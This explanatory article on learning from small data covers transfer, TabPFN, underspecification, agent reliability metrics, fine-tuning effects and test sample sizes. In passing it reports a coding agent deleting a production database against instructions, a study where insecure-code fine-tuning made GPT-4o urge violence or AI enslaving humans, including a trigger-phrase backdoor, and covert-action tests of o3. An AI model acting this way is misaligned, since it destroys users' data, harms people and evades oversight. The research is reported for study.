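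With *transfer*, the assumptions come from other data. The clinic could take a network that another team trained on a million labelled pictures, keep its features and train only a new last layer on its own scans. That leaves perhaps 2,000 parameters to set instead of 25 million. The clinic assumes that features learned from those pictures can also separate its healthy and ill patients. This assumption fails if the original training discarded the faint texture that marks the disease.

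### Choosing and correcting examples

A developer can also get more from each label by choosing which cases to label. Suppose patients are ill exactly when a blood measurement is above an unknown cut-off. A clinic can rank 1,024 stored blood samples by this measurement and test the middle one for the disease. The result shows which half contains the cut-off. By repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining samples, the clinic can narrow the cut-off down to about 0.1% of the samples in ten tests. With randomly chosen patients, it would need about 2,000 tests for similar precision.

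This calculation assumes that a single cut-off exists and that every test result is right, since one wrong result can send the search into the wrong half. Real problems also lack such a clear way to choose the next case. In Hofman and colleagues' synthetic table, an ensemble that chose examples by epistemic uncertainty did worse than a single network given random ones. Choosing examples by uncertainty is still attractive where each one is expensive. Sandia's *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* (2021), from a US nuclear weapons laboratory, sets out a plan to separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty and direct further sampling at the reducible part.

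People also have limited time to check labels. *Can AI get the right answer from noisy data?* (Hutterer, 2025) describes experiments at Los Alamos in which researchers deliberately mislabelled data. Mislabelling extreme cases did more damage than mislabelling typical ones, and a few wrong labels were enough to mislead a model. The researchers therefore advise checking the unusual examples first.

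*Targeted correction* means telling a model which cue it has wrongly learned. Suppose the clinic's staff usually scan the sickest patients with a portable machine that prints a mark in the corner of each image. The mark appears on 28 of the 30 diseased training scans and on 14 of the 270 healthy ones. A model that uses only the mark would classify 284 of the 300 scans correctly, or 95%, without learning anything about the disease. A radiologist can rule out every such model with one sentence, "ignore the corner".

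The computer scientist Chelsea Finn hypothesises that combining training data with small amounts of information about models' misconceptions can make the models robust, according to *Chelsea Finn*, a profile by Schmidt Sciences, the foundation that funds her project. In Clarify, a system she and colleagues presented in 2024, a person describes a model's repeated mistake in a short text, and software uses the description to change how much each training example counts. Clarify depends on someone noticing the mistake, and it can't supply missing examples. The clinic has only two diseased scans without the mark, so a model trained with much more weight on them may memorise those two patients.

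### TabPFN

*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN, a neural network that predicts one column of a table from the others, for instance a diagnosis from age and blood tests. TabPFN combines a prior with transfer, but its prior consists of artificial tables instead of a formula.

1. A program draws a random causal graph, in which some quantities determine others through randomly chosen functions, such as small neural networks or decision trees, with noise added at each step.
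2. The program sends random numbers through the graph, records some of the quantities as columns and one as the answer, and adds complications such as missing values.
3. The program hides the answers in some rows, and the network learns to predict them from the other rows.

Training the network on about 100 million such tables took two weeks on eight graphics cards. To use it, a doctor supplies a table of patients with known diagnoses and new patients whose diagnoses are unknown. The network processes all the rows together and predicts the missing diagnoses in one pass, without changing its parameters. This is *in-context learning*, which language models also use when they pick up a task from examples in a prompt.

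Hollmann and colleagues interpret this as approximate Bayesian model averaging over all the causal graphs that could have produced the table. The program that generates the graphs is the prior, so TabPFN predicts well to the extent that real tables resemble the artificial ones.

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 29 classification datasets, each with at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns. With default settings, TabPFN had an average normalised AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost, the strongest of the other methods, which combines many small decision trees. Normalisation gives the best method on each dataset a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0, so a small difference in actual AUROC can produce a large difference in normalised scores. TabPFN also matched CatBoost's default performance with half as many training rows, which is more telling than the gap in normalised scores.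 It took 2.8 seconds on average and beat methods that had been tuned for four hours.

Hollmann and colleagues also report that, with 10,000 training rows and 10 columns, TabPFN took 0.2 seconds to make one prediction, while CatBoost took 0.0002 seconds. They expect conventional methods to do better on larger tables and on numerical predictions with many abrupt jumps. Later versions accept much larger tables, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report on the latest version by its developer, Prior Labs.

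| Version | Year | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-v1 | 2023 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN-v2 (the version described above) | 2025 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

### Where the artificial prior falls short

A method that does well on random splits of one table may do less well on data from a new hospital. *Beyond IID* (2026), from a team that includes Prior Labs staff, tested this on 142 datasets. Some used *grouped* splits, which keep all the rows from one source, such as a hospital, together in either the training or the test data. Models like TabPFN did best on small tables and random splits, but conventional methods did better on grouped data and very large tables.

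Prior Labs says that TabPFN-3.5, released in September 2026, ranks first overall on this benchmark and six others. It acknowledges in its report that tuned groups of conventional neural networks still lead on grouped data, on predictions about later periods and on large tables. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best methods for grouped data and for predictions about later periods, although Prior Labs evaluated the grouped data slightly differently from the benchmark's procedure. The clinic could download and test the model, but the licence requires a separate agreement for commercial or production use.

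Tests by outside teams on medical data are less favourable. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN-2.5 with twelve conventional methods on twelve medical tasks. TabPFN-2.5 beat the best conventional method on two tasks and lost on ten, mostly by less than 0.02 in AUROC, and its median running time was 5.5 times as long. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TabPFN, because the researchers picked the best of the twelve methods for each task after seeing the results. The datasets ranged from 788 to 139,528 patients, so this was only partly a test of small data. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) also reports mixed results for TabPFN-3, which scored slightly higher than two tree-based methods on diabetes and heart disease data but lower on two intensive-care databases.

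In *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026) compared TabPFN-2.5 with Gaussian processes on numerical predictions. The user of a Gaussian process states its prior explicitly by choosing a kernel. The researchers used their own Gaussian process software with its default settings. The table shows median errors over 20 runs for two mathematical test functions with ten inputs and little noise. An error of 1 equals one standard deviation of the answers.

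| Function | Training examples | Gaussian process | TabPFN-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank | 100 | 0.011 | 0.512 |
| Griewank | 400 | 0.007 | 0.100 |
| Rosenbrock | 100 | 0.459 | 0.379 |
| Rosenbrock | 400 | 0.337 | 0.105 |

The Gaussian process's kernel suited the Griewank function so well that 100 examples were nearly enough to learn it, while TabPFN still had a substantial error with 400. The same kernel suited the Rosenbrock function badly, and TabPFN gained far more from the extra data than the Gaussian process did. Changing the kernel greatly improved the Gaussian process, but a user has to recognise that the kernel is the problem.

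A lower error doesn't guarantee better uncertainty estimates. In an engineering problem about buckling with only 40 examples and little noise, the Gaussian process had less than half TabPFN's error (0.174 against 0.419). But its 95% intervals were much too narrow, and it scored more than twice as badly on a measure that penalises wide intervals and values that fall outside them. Each method won on one of two real datasets. A good explicit prior can therefore be more useful than training on 100 million artificial tables, but TabPFN is a reasonable choice for users who don't know which prior suits their problem.

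### Equal scores, different behaviour

The clinic's model that relies on the corner mark could have the same test score as a model that recognises the disease. If a new scanner prints no marks, the clinic's model misses almost every ill patient, while the other model may work as before. Testing can't reveal this difference if the test scans come from the same machines as the training scans.

D'Amour and colleagues named this problem *underspecification* in 2020. They trained groups of models that differed only in their random starting values or other arbitrary choices. The models for retinal images did about equally well on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on images from a camera type missing from the training data. Models for everyday pictures, language and medical records showed similar differences. They recommended extra tests for the conditions that matter in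 use, though such tests help only with conditions that someone has thought of.

### One patient, several risks

Later work has examined what this means for individual patients. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, used records of 40,830 people who had had a heart attack, 2,851 of whom died within 30 days. They fitted one model to all the records and another of the same type to a random sample of 500 patients, 35 of whom died. Both models used the same eight patient characteristics.

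Riley and colleagues used the *bootstrap* to see how much chance affected each model. For the smaller model, this means drawing a patient at random 500 times from the original 500, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and fitting the model again. They did this 10,000 times and recorded each refitted model's risk estimates for the same five people. The smaller model estimated one person's risk at 24%, but the middle 95% of estimates from its refitted versions ranged from about 8% to 58%. The intervals from the model fitted to all the patients were much narrower.

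These differences can change treatment. In another of their examples, a man wants a biopsy for prostate cancer only if his risk is at least 5%. He would have the biopsy based on the fitted model's estimate of 5.1%, but not based on the average over the refitted models, which is 4.7%. Riley and colleagues prefer the average because it accounts for the model's uncertainty.

A larger sample reduces the problem but may not remove it. *Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores* found substantial instability in individual heart-disease risks at the sample sizes developers typically use, around 10,000 people or fewer. Much of the instability remained among the third of models with the best discrimination or calibration, so good overall performance didn't ensure stable individual predictions. Many medical models have far less data. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in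 studies developing prediction models* cites a review in which 67% of studies had a high risk of bias because their samples were too small.

Some statisticians object to showing patients an interval around a risk, because a risk of, say, 24% already expresses uncertainty about what will happen, and a second layer may confuse or worry people. Riley and colleagues accept that doctors shouldn't always mention the interval, but want developers to calculate it. This seems right, because the average risk is enough for choosing between treatments now, but the interval helps show whether it is worth getting more information first. Riley and colleagues describe a study of cancer patients that identified those whose interval included the 20% treatment threshold and suggested collecting more information about them. The study's predictions were also more uncertain for Black patients than for other groups,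 which the risk estimates alone would not have shown.

The bootstrap measures only how much the results vary with which patients happened to be in the sample. The refitted models can all make the same error, as the members of an ensemble can, for instance if all 500 patients came from one hospital with unusually good care.

### Storms stronger than the training data

Rare extremes are harder to predict because the training data may contain no similar example. A single decision tree predicts averages of the labels in its training data, so it can never predict a wind speed above the highest one there. A neural network can, but many networks that fit the ordinary cases equally well would give different predictions for extremes. Training to minimize average loss also puts little weight on rare cases. If one training case in 10,000 is an extreme storm, a loss 100 times the usual size on those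 storms raises the average by only about 1%.

Sun and colleagues tested this in 2025 with FourCastNet, an AI weather model. They trained one version on all the weather data from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same data without tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale. They tested both on category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The two versions were about equally accurate for global weather, but the one trained without strong storms couldn't forecast the category 5 storms accurately and underpredicted their strength. This is another case of underspecification that a global accuracy score would not have revealed.

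In a further experiment, Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean basin, and the model still had some skill at forecasting category 5 storms there. It had apparently transferred what it learned from strong storms elsewhere. This suggests that a model may not need local examples of an extreme event if it has seen similar events in other places.

The problem also affects forecasts of storm paths. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, another AI model, predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better overall than physics-based models, but did worse on rare storms that turned suddenly. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2026 that physics-based models also outperform AI models at forecasting record-breaking weather. Physics-based models have an advantage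 in these cases because their equations still apply in conditions that nobody has recorded, although they too contain approximations that developers tuned to past weather.

Newer AI models do better on real cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three probabilistic models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use improved on the physics-based ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than over the whole globe. This is compatible with Sun and colleagues' finding, because they deliberately removed similar storms from the training data, while a dangerous real cyclone can still resemble storms the model was trained on. Together, the two results suggest that AI models can forecast severe storms well when they have learned from comparable ones, but that their record on such storms is weak evidence of how well they would forecast unprecedented ones.

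One possible remedy is to create the missing examples. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) uses the term *gray swans* for plausible extreme events that nobody has observed. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. Hakim and Agrawal used a weather model to find small changes to its starting conditions that would have sent it west into the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy went in 2012. The resulting storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's, which indicates a stronger storm. They suggest that such storms could serve as training data, among other uses. The storms would be only as realistic as the weather model that produced them, and there are no observations of such extreme storms to check the model against.

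## Learning from instructions and small fine-tuning sets

Suppose the clinic wants a language model to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. It could write an instruction, such as "mark a message urgent if the patient may need care today". It could use in-context learning, putting five sorted messages in the prompt for the model to infer the pattern from. Or it could fine-tune the model on 300 sorted messages. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists in-context learning and fine-tuning among the usual ways to adapt a large pretrained model to a particular task.

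An instruction takes a minute to write and applies even to new kinds of message, but people can disagree about what "may need care" means. Examples show how the clinic decided particular cases but not why, so several rules may fit them. Fine-tuning can use far more examples than anyone would paste into a prompt, but it also changes the model's parameters, so it can affect answers unrelated to sorting messages.

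Whichever method the clinic chooses, it supplies only a small part of the information the model needs. The rest comes from the model's earlier training, which acts like a prior. A model may not follow even a clear instruction. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that in-context learning is an approximate form of Bayesian inference. The text used to train a model comes from many different tasks. On their account, the model behaves as if it used the prompt to work out which task $t$ it faces, then averaged over the possibilities:

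$$p(y \mid x, \text{prompt}) = \sum_t p(y \mid x, t)\, p(t \mid \text{prompt}).$$

Suppose two rules are equally plausible at first. Under rule A, messages that mention pain are urgent, and under rule B, messages that describe a sudden change are urgent. The prompt contains four labelled messages. Three fit both rules equally well, but the fourth message's label has a probability of 90% under rule A and 10% under rule B. That one message raises the probability of rule A from 50% to 90%.

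The model needs more examples if the clinic's rule is unusual. If a rule starts with a probability of one in a thousand, the model needs four such decisive messages before the rule becomes more likely than the alternative. This would explain why a few examples are often enough for a familiar task but not for a clinic's private conventions.

Several tests don't fit the Bayesian account well. Bayesian inference from independent examples gives the same result whatever their order, but Lu and colleagues found in 2021 that reordering the examples could move a model's accuracy from near the best known results to near chance. Min and colleagues reported in 2022 that replacing the correct labels with random ones often reduced accuracy only slightly. The Bayesian account could accommodate that result, since the examples may mainly help the model recognise a familiar task. But a model that uses the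 examples this way won't learn the clinic's own rule from the labels.

Falck and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2024. Suppose a Bayesian forecaster with a flat prior has seen 7 urgent messages out of 10. It gives the next message an 8/12, or 67%, chance of being urgent. If that message is urgent, the forecast for the one after it rises to 9/13, and otherwise it falls to 8/13. Weighted by their probabilities, these two forecasts average exactly 67%, because a Bayesian forecaster can't expect its forecast to move in a known direction. Falck and colleagues found that language models violated this property, and that their uncertainty didn't shrink with more examples as Bayesian inference requires.

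The Bayesian account works better in controlled settings. In 2025, Wurgaft and colleagues trained small networks on artificial tasks and found that a Bayesian mixture of two strategies, memorising and generalising, predicted the networks' behaviour well. The formula therefore helps explain why prior training matters, but the clinic can't assume that a model's confidence after five examples is the correct Bayesian one.

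### When the agent should ask

On a Wednesday, a manager tells the clinic's AI agent to cancel a doctor's Thursday appointments. She may mean tomorrow's appointments or every Thursday's. The agent can find out by asking, as with the question about the Harry Potter film. Kirchhof and colleagues call this *underspecification uncertainty*. It includes cases where the user leaves out a detail and cases where even the task is unclear at the start of the conversation.

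Whether the agent should ask depends on costs, as with referring a scan to a radiologist. Let $p$ be the probability of the likeliest reading, $L$ the cost of acting on a wrong reading and $q$ the cost of a question. If the reply settles the matter, asking is better when

$$(1-p)L > q.$$

If a wrong cancellation takes staff 20 minutes to undo and a question takes one minute, the agent should ask unless it is at least 95% sure. If it only drafts a list of cancellations for the manager to check, a wrong reading may take two minutes to fix, so the agent should go ahead when it is at least 50% sure.

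The formula assumes the user knows the answer. If she doesn't, asking her takes time and resolves nothing. Kirchhof and colleagues suggest that a system should then explain why it is uncertain, what the options are and what further information would help.

Estimating $p$ is the hard part, because an agent that assumes "tomorrow" in every run will look certain. Developers could test this with pairs of instructions, one ambiguous and one precise, and count how often the agent asks for clarification on each. They need both counts because an agent that asks about everything would score perfectly on the ambiguous ones.

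### Twelve metrics for an agent

Rabanser and colleagues built the broadest test so far of how agents respond to rewording, repetition and other changes. They reviewed fields such as aviation and nuclear power, found four recurring concerns, and defined twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
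| | Action mix | Whether runs use each kind of action equally often |
| | Action order | Whether runs take actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How little cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
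| Predictability | Calibration | One minus the expected calibration error |
| | Discrimination | The AUROC of the agent's stated confidence |
| | Brier | One minus the Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | One minus the average severity of violations, in tasks that have any |

The overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, using only the Brier metric for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

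They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA's questions require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and the researchers used the 165 questions in its validation set. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so they used only the other 26.

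Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the service allowed it, the researchers set the sampling temperature to zero, so differences between runs came from sources such as rounding in parallel calculations and server load. They also had GPT-4o reword each instruction five times, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments typical of hasty users. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

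### Ninety percent, eight times in a row

If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat{p}$ of its runs of a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2.$$

The score is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed. An agent that succeeds in 90% of independent runs scores $(1.8-1)^2 = 0.64$. Its chance of completing eight runs in a row is $0.9^8$, or 43%. If the clinic used this agent to send one reminder letter every working day, it would usually see a failure within two weeks.

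Accuracy alone doesn't determine either figure. These invented agents face the same ten tasks, and the last column gives the average over tasks:

| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Eight successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 0.64 | 43% |
| Always succeeds on nine tasks, always fails on one | 90% | 1.00 | 90% |
| Always fails | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |

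The clinic could use the agent in the middle row safely by having staff do the task that the agent fails. This wouldn't work with the agent in the top row, because it may fail any task on any day.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a result from the original τ-bench paper, in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at retail tasks but succeeded on all eight attempts for only 25% of tasks. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 2%, which is 61% raised to the eighth power. GPT-4o must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. Testers have to repeat individual tasks because a calculation from average accuracy would have greatly underestimated how often GPT-4o succeeded on all eight attempts.

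Five runs give only a rough measure of consistency. An agent with a true success rate of 90% has a 59% chance of succeeding in all five and getting a perfect score. Over many such tests, it would average 0.71 instead of the 0.64 implied by its true success rate, and an agent that succeeds half the time would average 0.20 instead of zero. Rabanser and colleagues explain in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* that the metric describes the runs they observed and isn't meant to estimate a long-run rate. Their preprint used a different formula that mistakenly gave zero to any task with mixed results, so its consistency scores aren't comparable with the current ones.

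### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker's scores for four of the 15 agents show how the metrics can diverge:

| Rank | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Prompt robustness |
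|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 15 | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

The most accurate agent ranked third. Its calibration was fairly good, but its discrimination was 0.54, so its confidence was barely better than chance at separating its successes from its failures. Across models, calibration has improved noticeably in recent releases. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

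Across repeated runs, outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

Reworded instructions revealed clearer differences between the models than technical faults did. Prompt robustness ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. The agent with the lowest score had an accuracy of 52.8%, which hastily worded instructions alone would reduce to roughly 40%. Rewording did more harm on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because τ-bench leaves an agent few valid actions, so a slight misreading often leads to the same result, while on GAIA it can start a different web search.

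Most agents scored close to 1 for robustness to faults, but the test may have been too easy. In the published pseudocode, each tool call has a 20% chance of a fault. The test program itself then retries the call up to three times, and the retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three fail about 10% of the time, so the agent would encounter a fault on only about 2% of its calls.

Recent models also broke fewer rules. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation, and serious violations were rare.

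### Do the metrics measure the right thing?

An agent can get a high consistency score by failing every time. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists an accuracy of 20.5% on τ-bench and an outcome consistency of 0.76 for that 2024 model, while the university's *GPT-5.2* page lists 60.3% and 0.80 for the newer model. Claude 3 Haiku also has perfect prompt robustness, compared with 0.87 for GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 would still succeed on about 53% of reworded tasks. Rabanser and colleagues want reliability metrics to be independent of accuracy, which is reasonable for diagnosing faults but makes a reliability score insufficient on its own for choosing an agent.

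The ranking also depends on how the metrics are weighted. Predictability accounts for about three quarters of the difference in overall score between the top and bottom agents. Averaging only consistency and robustness would swap the top two and lift the agent with 16.7% accuracy from last place to about eleventh, ahead of at least three agents with accuracies of 44% to 53%. A review on PREreview objects that equal weights don't suit every use and that correlated metrics may count the same property twice. It also questions the use of self-reported confidence and of a language model to judge how harmful violations are. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can change the weights or drop metrics, and they defend self-reported confidence as the only kind that ordinary users of commercial models can get.

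The claim that reliability "lags" also depends on comparing two different scales. An agent with 16.7% accuracy already scores 0.69 for reliability, so the reliability score has much less room to rise. In the blog post *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy, and that a straight-line projection would reach full reliability in three years. They don't believe the projection, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. The finding that current agents still vary between runs and react to wording is firmer, because it doesn't depend on how the two trends compare.

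Agents may become more consistent as their accuracy rises, and they must as it nears 100%, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran five agents repeatedly on 39 tasks that involved reproducing published research results from the research code. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent. But high accuracy did not make the agents more predictable. They succeeded in 93% of runs but stated an average confidence of 32%, and they were no better than random guessing at telling their successes from their failures.

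Khanal and colleagues ran ten open models on 396 tasks of varying length, three times each in two setups. In software engineering, average scores for partial completion fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing they fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Success rates varied more from task to task on long tasks than on short ones, especially for the strongest models. Khanal and colleagues read this variation as a sign of capability, since a weak model that fails every long task shows none.

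Results also depend on the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. In Nadgir and colleagues' tests, the same GPT-5.4 model reached 95% accuracy with one scaffold and 51% with another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) examined nine benchmarks and found that rankings of model-scaffold pairs were very reproducible, scoring at least 0.94 out of 1. Rankings of models averaged over scaffolds scored between 0.15 and 0.84, and adding more tasks could not fix this. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold per benchmark, so their results apply more to the 15 agents they tested than to the 15 models themselves.

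Grading errors can make an agent look unreliable. If an agent assigns high confidence to a correct answer and the answer key is wrong, the test counts the agent as overconfident. Calibration improved noticeably when Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty τ-bench tasks. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that the papers introducing GAIA and τ-bench don't report how well their automatic graders agree with human ones.

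### What a small fine-tuning set can fix

Fine-tuning works best when the model already has the necessary knowledge and needs to learn how to use it. Zhou and colleagues reported in 2023 that 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to turn a large base model into a capable assistant. They concluded that most of the model's knowledge came from its original training and that the examples mainly taught it a format and style. A few hundred messages could teach the clinic's model to use the right labels and to treat requests for repeat prescriptions as routine.

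Knowledge that a model lacks is harder to add through fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that models learned examples containing new facts more slowly than examples consistent with what they already knew, and that they made more false statements as they learned the examples with new facts. A likely reason for the false statements is that such examples train a model to give answers it has no basis for.

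A small set can also teach the wrong rule. To make the agent ask about ambiguous requests, the clinic might fine-tune it on 200 of them, each followed by a question. Those examples fit both "ask when the request is unclear" and "always ask". The clinic would need to add clear requests that the agent carries out without asking.

Further training can improve calibration, as it did for the Qwen model's stated uncertainty, but it can also make a model lose the ability to do other tasks.

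### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a narrow training set can have effects well beyond its subject. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained no hostile opinions and no advice on anything but code.

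The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another language model graded the answers. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave *misaligned* answers about 20% of the time, for instance by recommending violence or saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, so the 20% partly reflects the choice of questions. The effect was weaker in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

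They used several controls to find the cause:

- A model fine-tuned on secure code showed no such change, so training on code was not enough to produce it.
- Another model learned from insecure code in conversations where the user asked for it for a class on computer security. It gave almost no misaligned answers, although the code had the same flaws.
- A model trained to comply with harmful requests accepted far more of them than the insecure-code model did, but it was much less likely to give misaligned answers to the open questions.
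- When the training examples had insecure code only if a particular phrase was in the prompt, the model gave misaligned answers almost only when that phrase was present. A test without the phrase would have missed the problem.

The control with the security class is the most informative because it suggests that the model learned from what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it, as well as from the code itself. Examples in which an assistant secretly supplies dangerous code fit both the narrow rule "write insecure code" and the broad rule "harm the user".

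Later studies support this explanation. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that such training strengthened a pattern of activations linked to villainous characters in the original training text. Adding this pattern to a normal model made it misaligned, and suppressing the pattern reduced the misalignment. Turner and colleagues produced the effect with bad medical advice instead of code, with misalignment rates of up to 40%. Soligo and colleagues, from the same group, found that a model could learn to limit its bad advice to one subject, but only if training also penalized changes in its behavior on other subjects. General misalignment was easier to learn and more stable.

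These experiments used data in which nearly every example was harmful, so they don't show that a few wrong labels would corrupt the clinic's model. The damage can also be reversed, as in the OpenAI study, where a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour. But the clinic would first have to notice the damage, and testing how well the model sorts messages would not reveal it.

### Training on principles

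If the examples fit more than one rule, developers could also train the model on the intended rule. One method, *inoculation prompting*, adds to the training examples an instruction that requests the unwanted behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Tan and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained this way showed much less misalignment when tested without the instruction. As with the security class, the instruction gives a reason for the flawed code that doesn't imply the assistant is malicious.

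In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a short set of written principles against covert action before it acted. In test scenarios that differed from the training scenarios, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which may explain part of the fall.

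Comparing one model before and after training can't show whether principles generalise better than examples, because the training included both the principles and examples of reasoning about them. A fair test would train copies of a model on the same situations, stating the principles for only some of them, then compare the copies in situations the training didn't cover. The clinic could run a small version of this test on its own messages by fine-tuning two copies on the same 300 labels and including a sentence of explanation with each label for one copy.

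## What a small test can show

The clinic would compare those two copies by counting their mistakes on a small set of messages, which leaves a lot of doubt about each copy's error rate. This doubt differs from predictive uncertainty, which is about a single case, as when the scan model gives one patient a 70% risk of disease. If the clinic can't tell whether the model misses 1% or 9% of diseased patients, testing it on more scans reduces that doubt without changing any patient's score. A clinic could know from 100,000 cases that a model is right 60% of the time and still be very unsure of each answer.

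### A test without failures

Suppose the model finds the disease in all 30 diseased test scans. Its observed miss rate is zero, but a model that misses some patients could have been lucky 30 times. If the true miss rate is $p$ and the scans are independent, the chance of no misses in $n$ scans is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance is only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

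The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 30 scans the exact bound is 9.5%, so the clinic can't rule out that the model misses nearly one ill patient in ten.

| Diseased scans, none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate | Total test scans, if 10% show disease |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 300 |
| 59 | 5.0% | 590 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 2,990 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 29,950 |

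The 95% describes the method. If the clinic used this rule on many models, the bound would be at or above the true miss rate at least 95% of the time. The clinic would need a prior to say that this model has a 95% probability of missing fewer than 9.5% of patients.

If the clinic requires the model to miss at most one diseased scan in twenty, it needs 59 diseased scans without a miss. Even a good model, with a true miss rate of 2%, would pass this test only 30% of the time. If the clinic allowed one miss, it would need 93 diseased scans for the same confidence.

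Testing twenty versions and keeping the best makes this result unreliable, as it does an accuracy score. If each version misses 9.5% of diseased scans on average, and their errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one finds the disease in all 30 scans.

### Miles without a death

Rarer harms require longer tests. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same bound to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the US. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

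A perfect record is the easiest case. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive if some crashes occur:

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if similar to the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

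The number in the second row is so large because an estimate that precise needs about 96 deaths. The third row assumes that the fleet really is 20% safer and gives it an 80% chance of showing this. A safer fleet has fewer deaths to count, so its death rate is harder to estimate precisely. The human rate also changes over time, and fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

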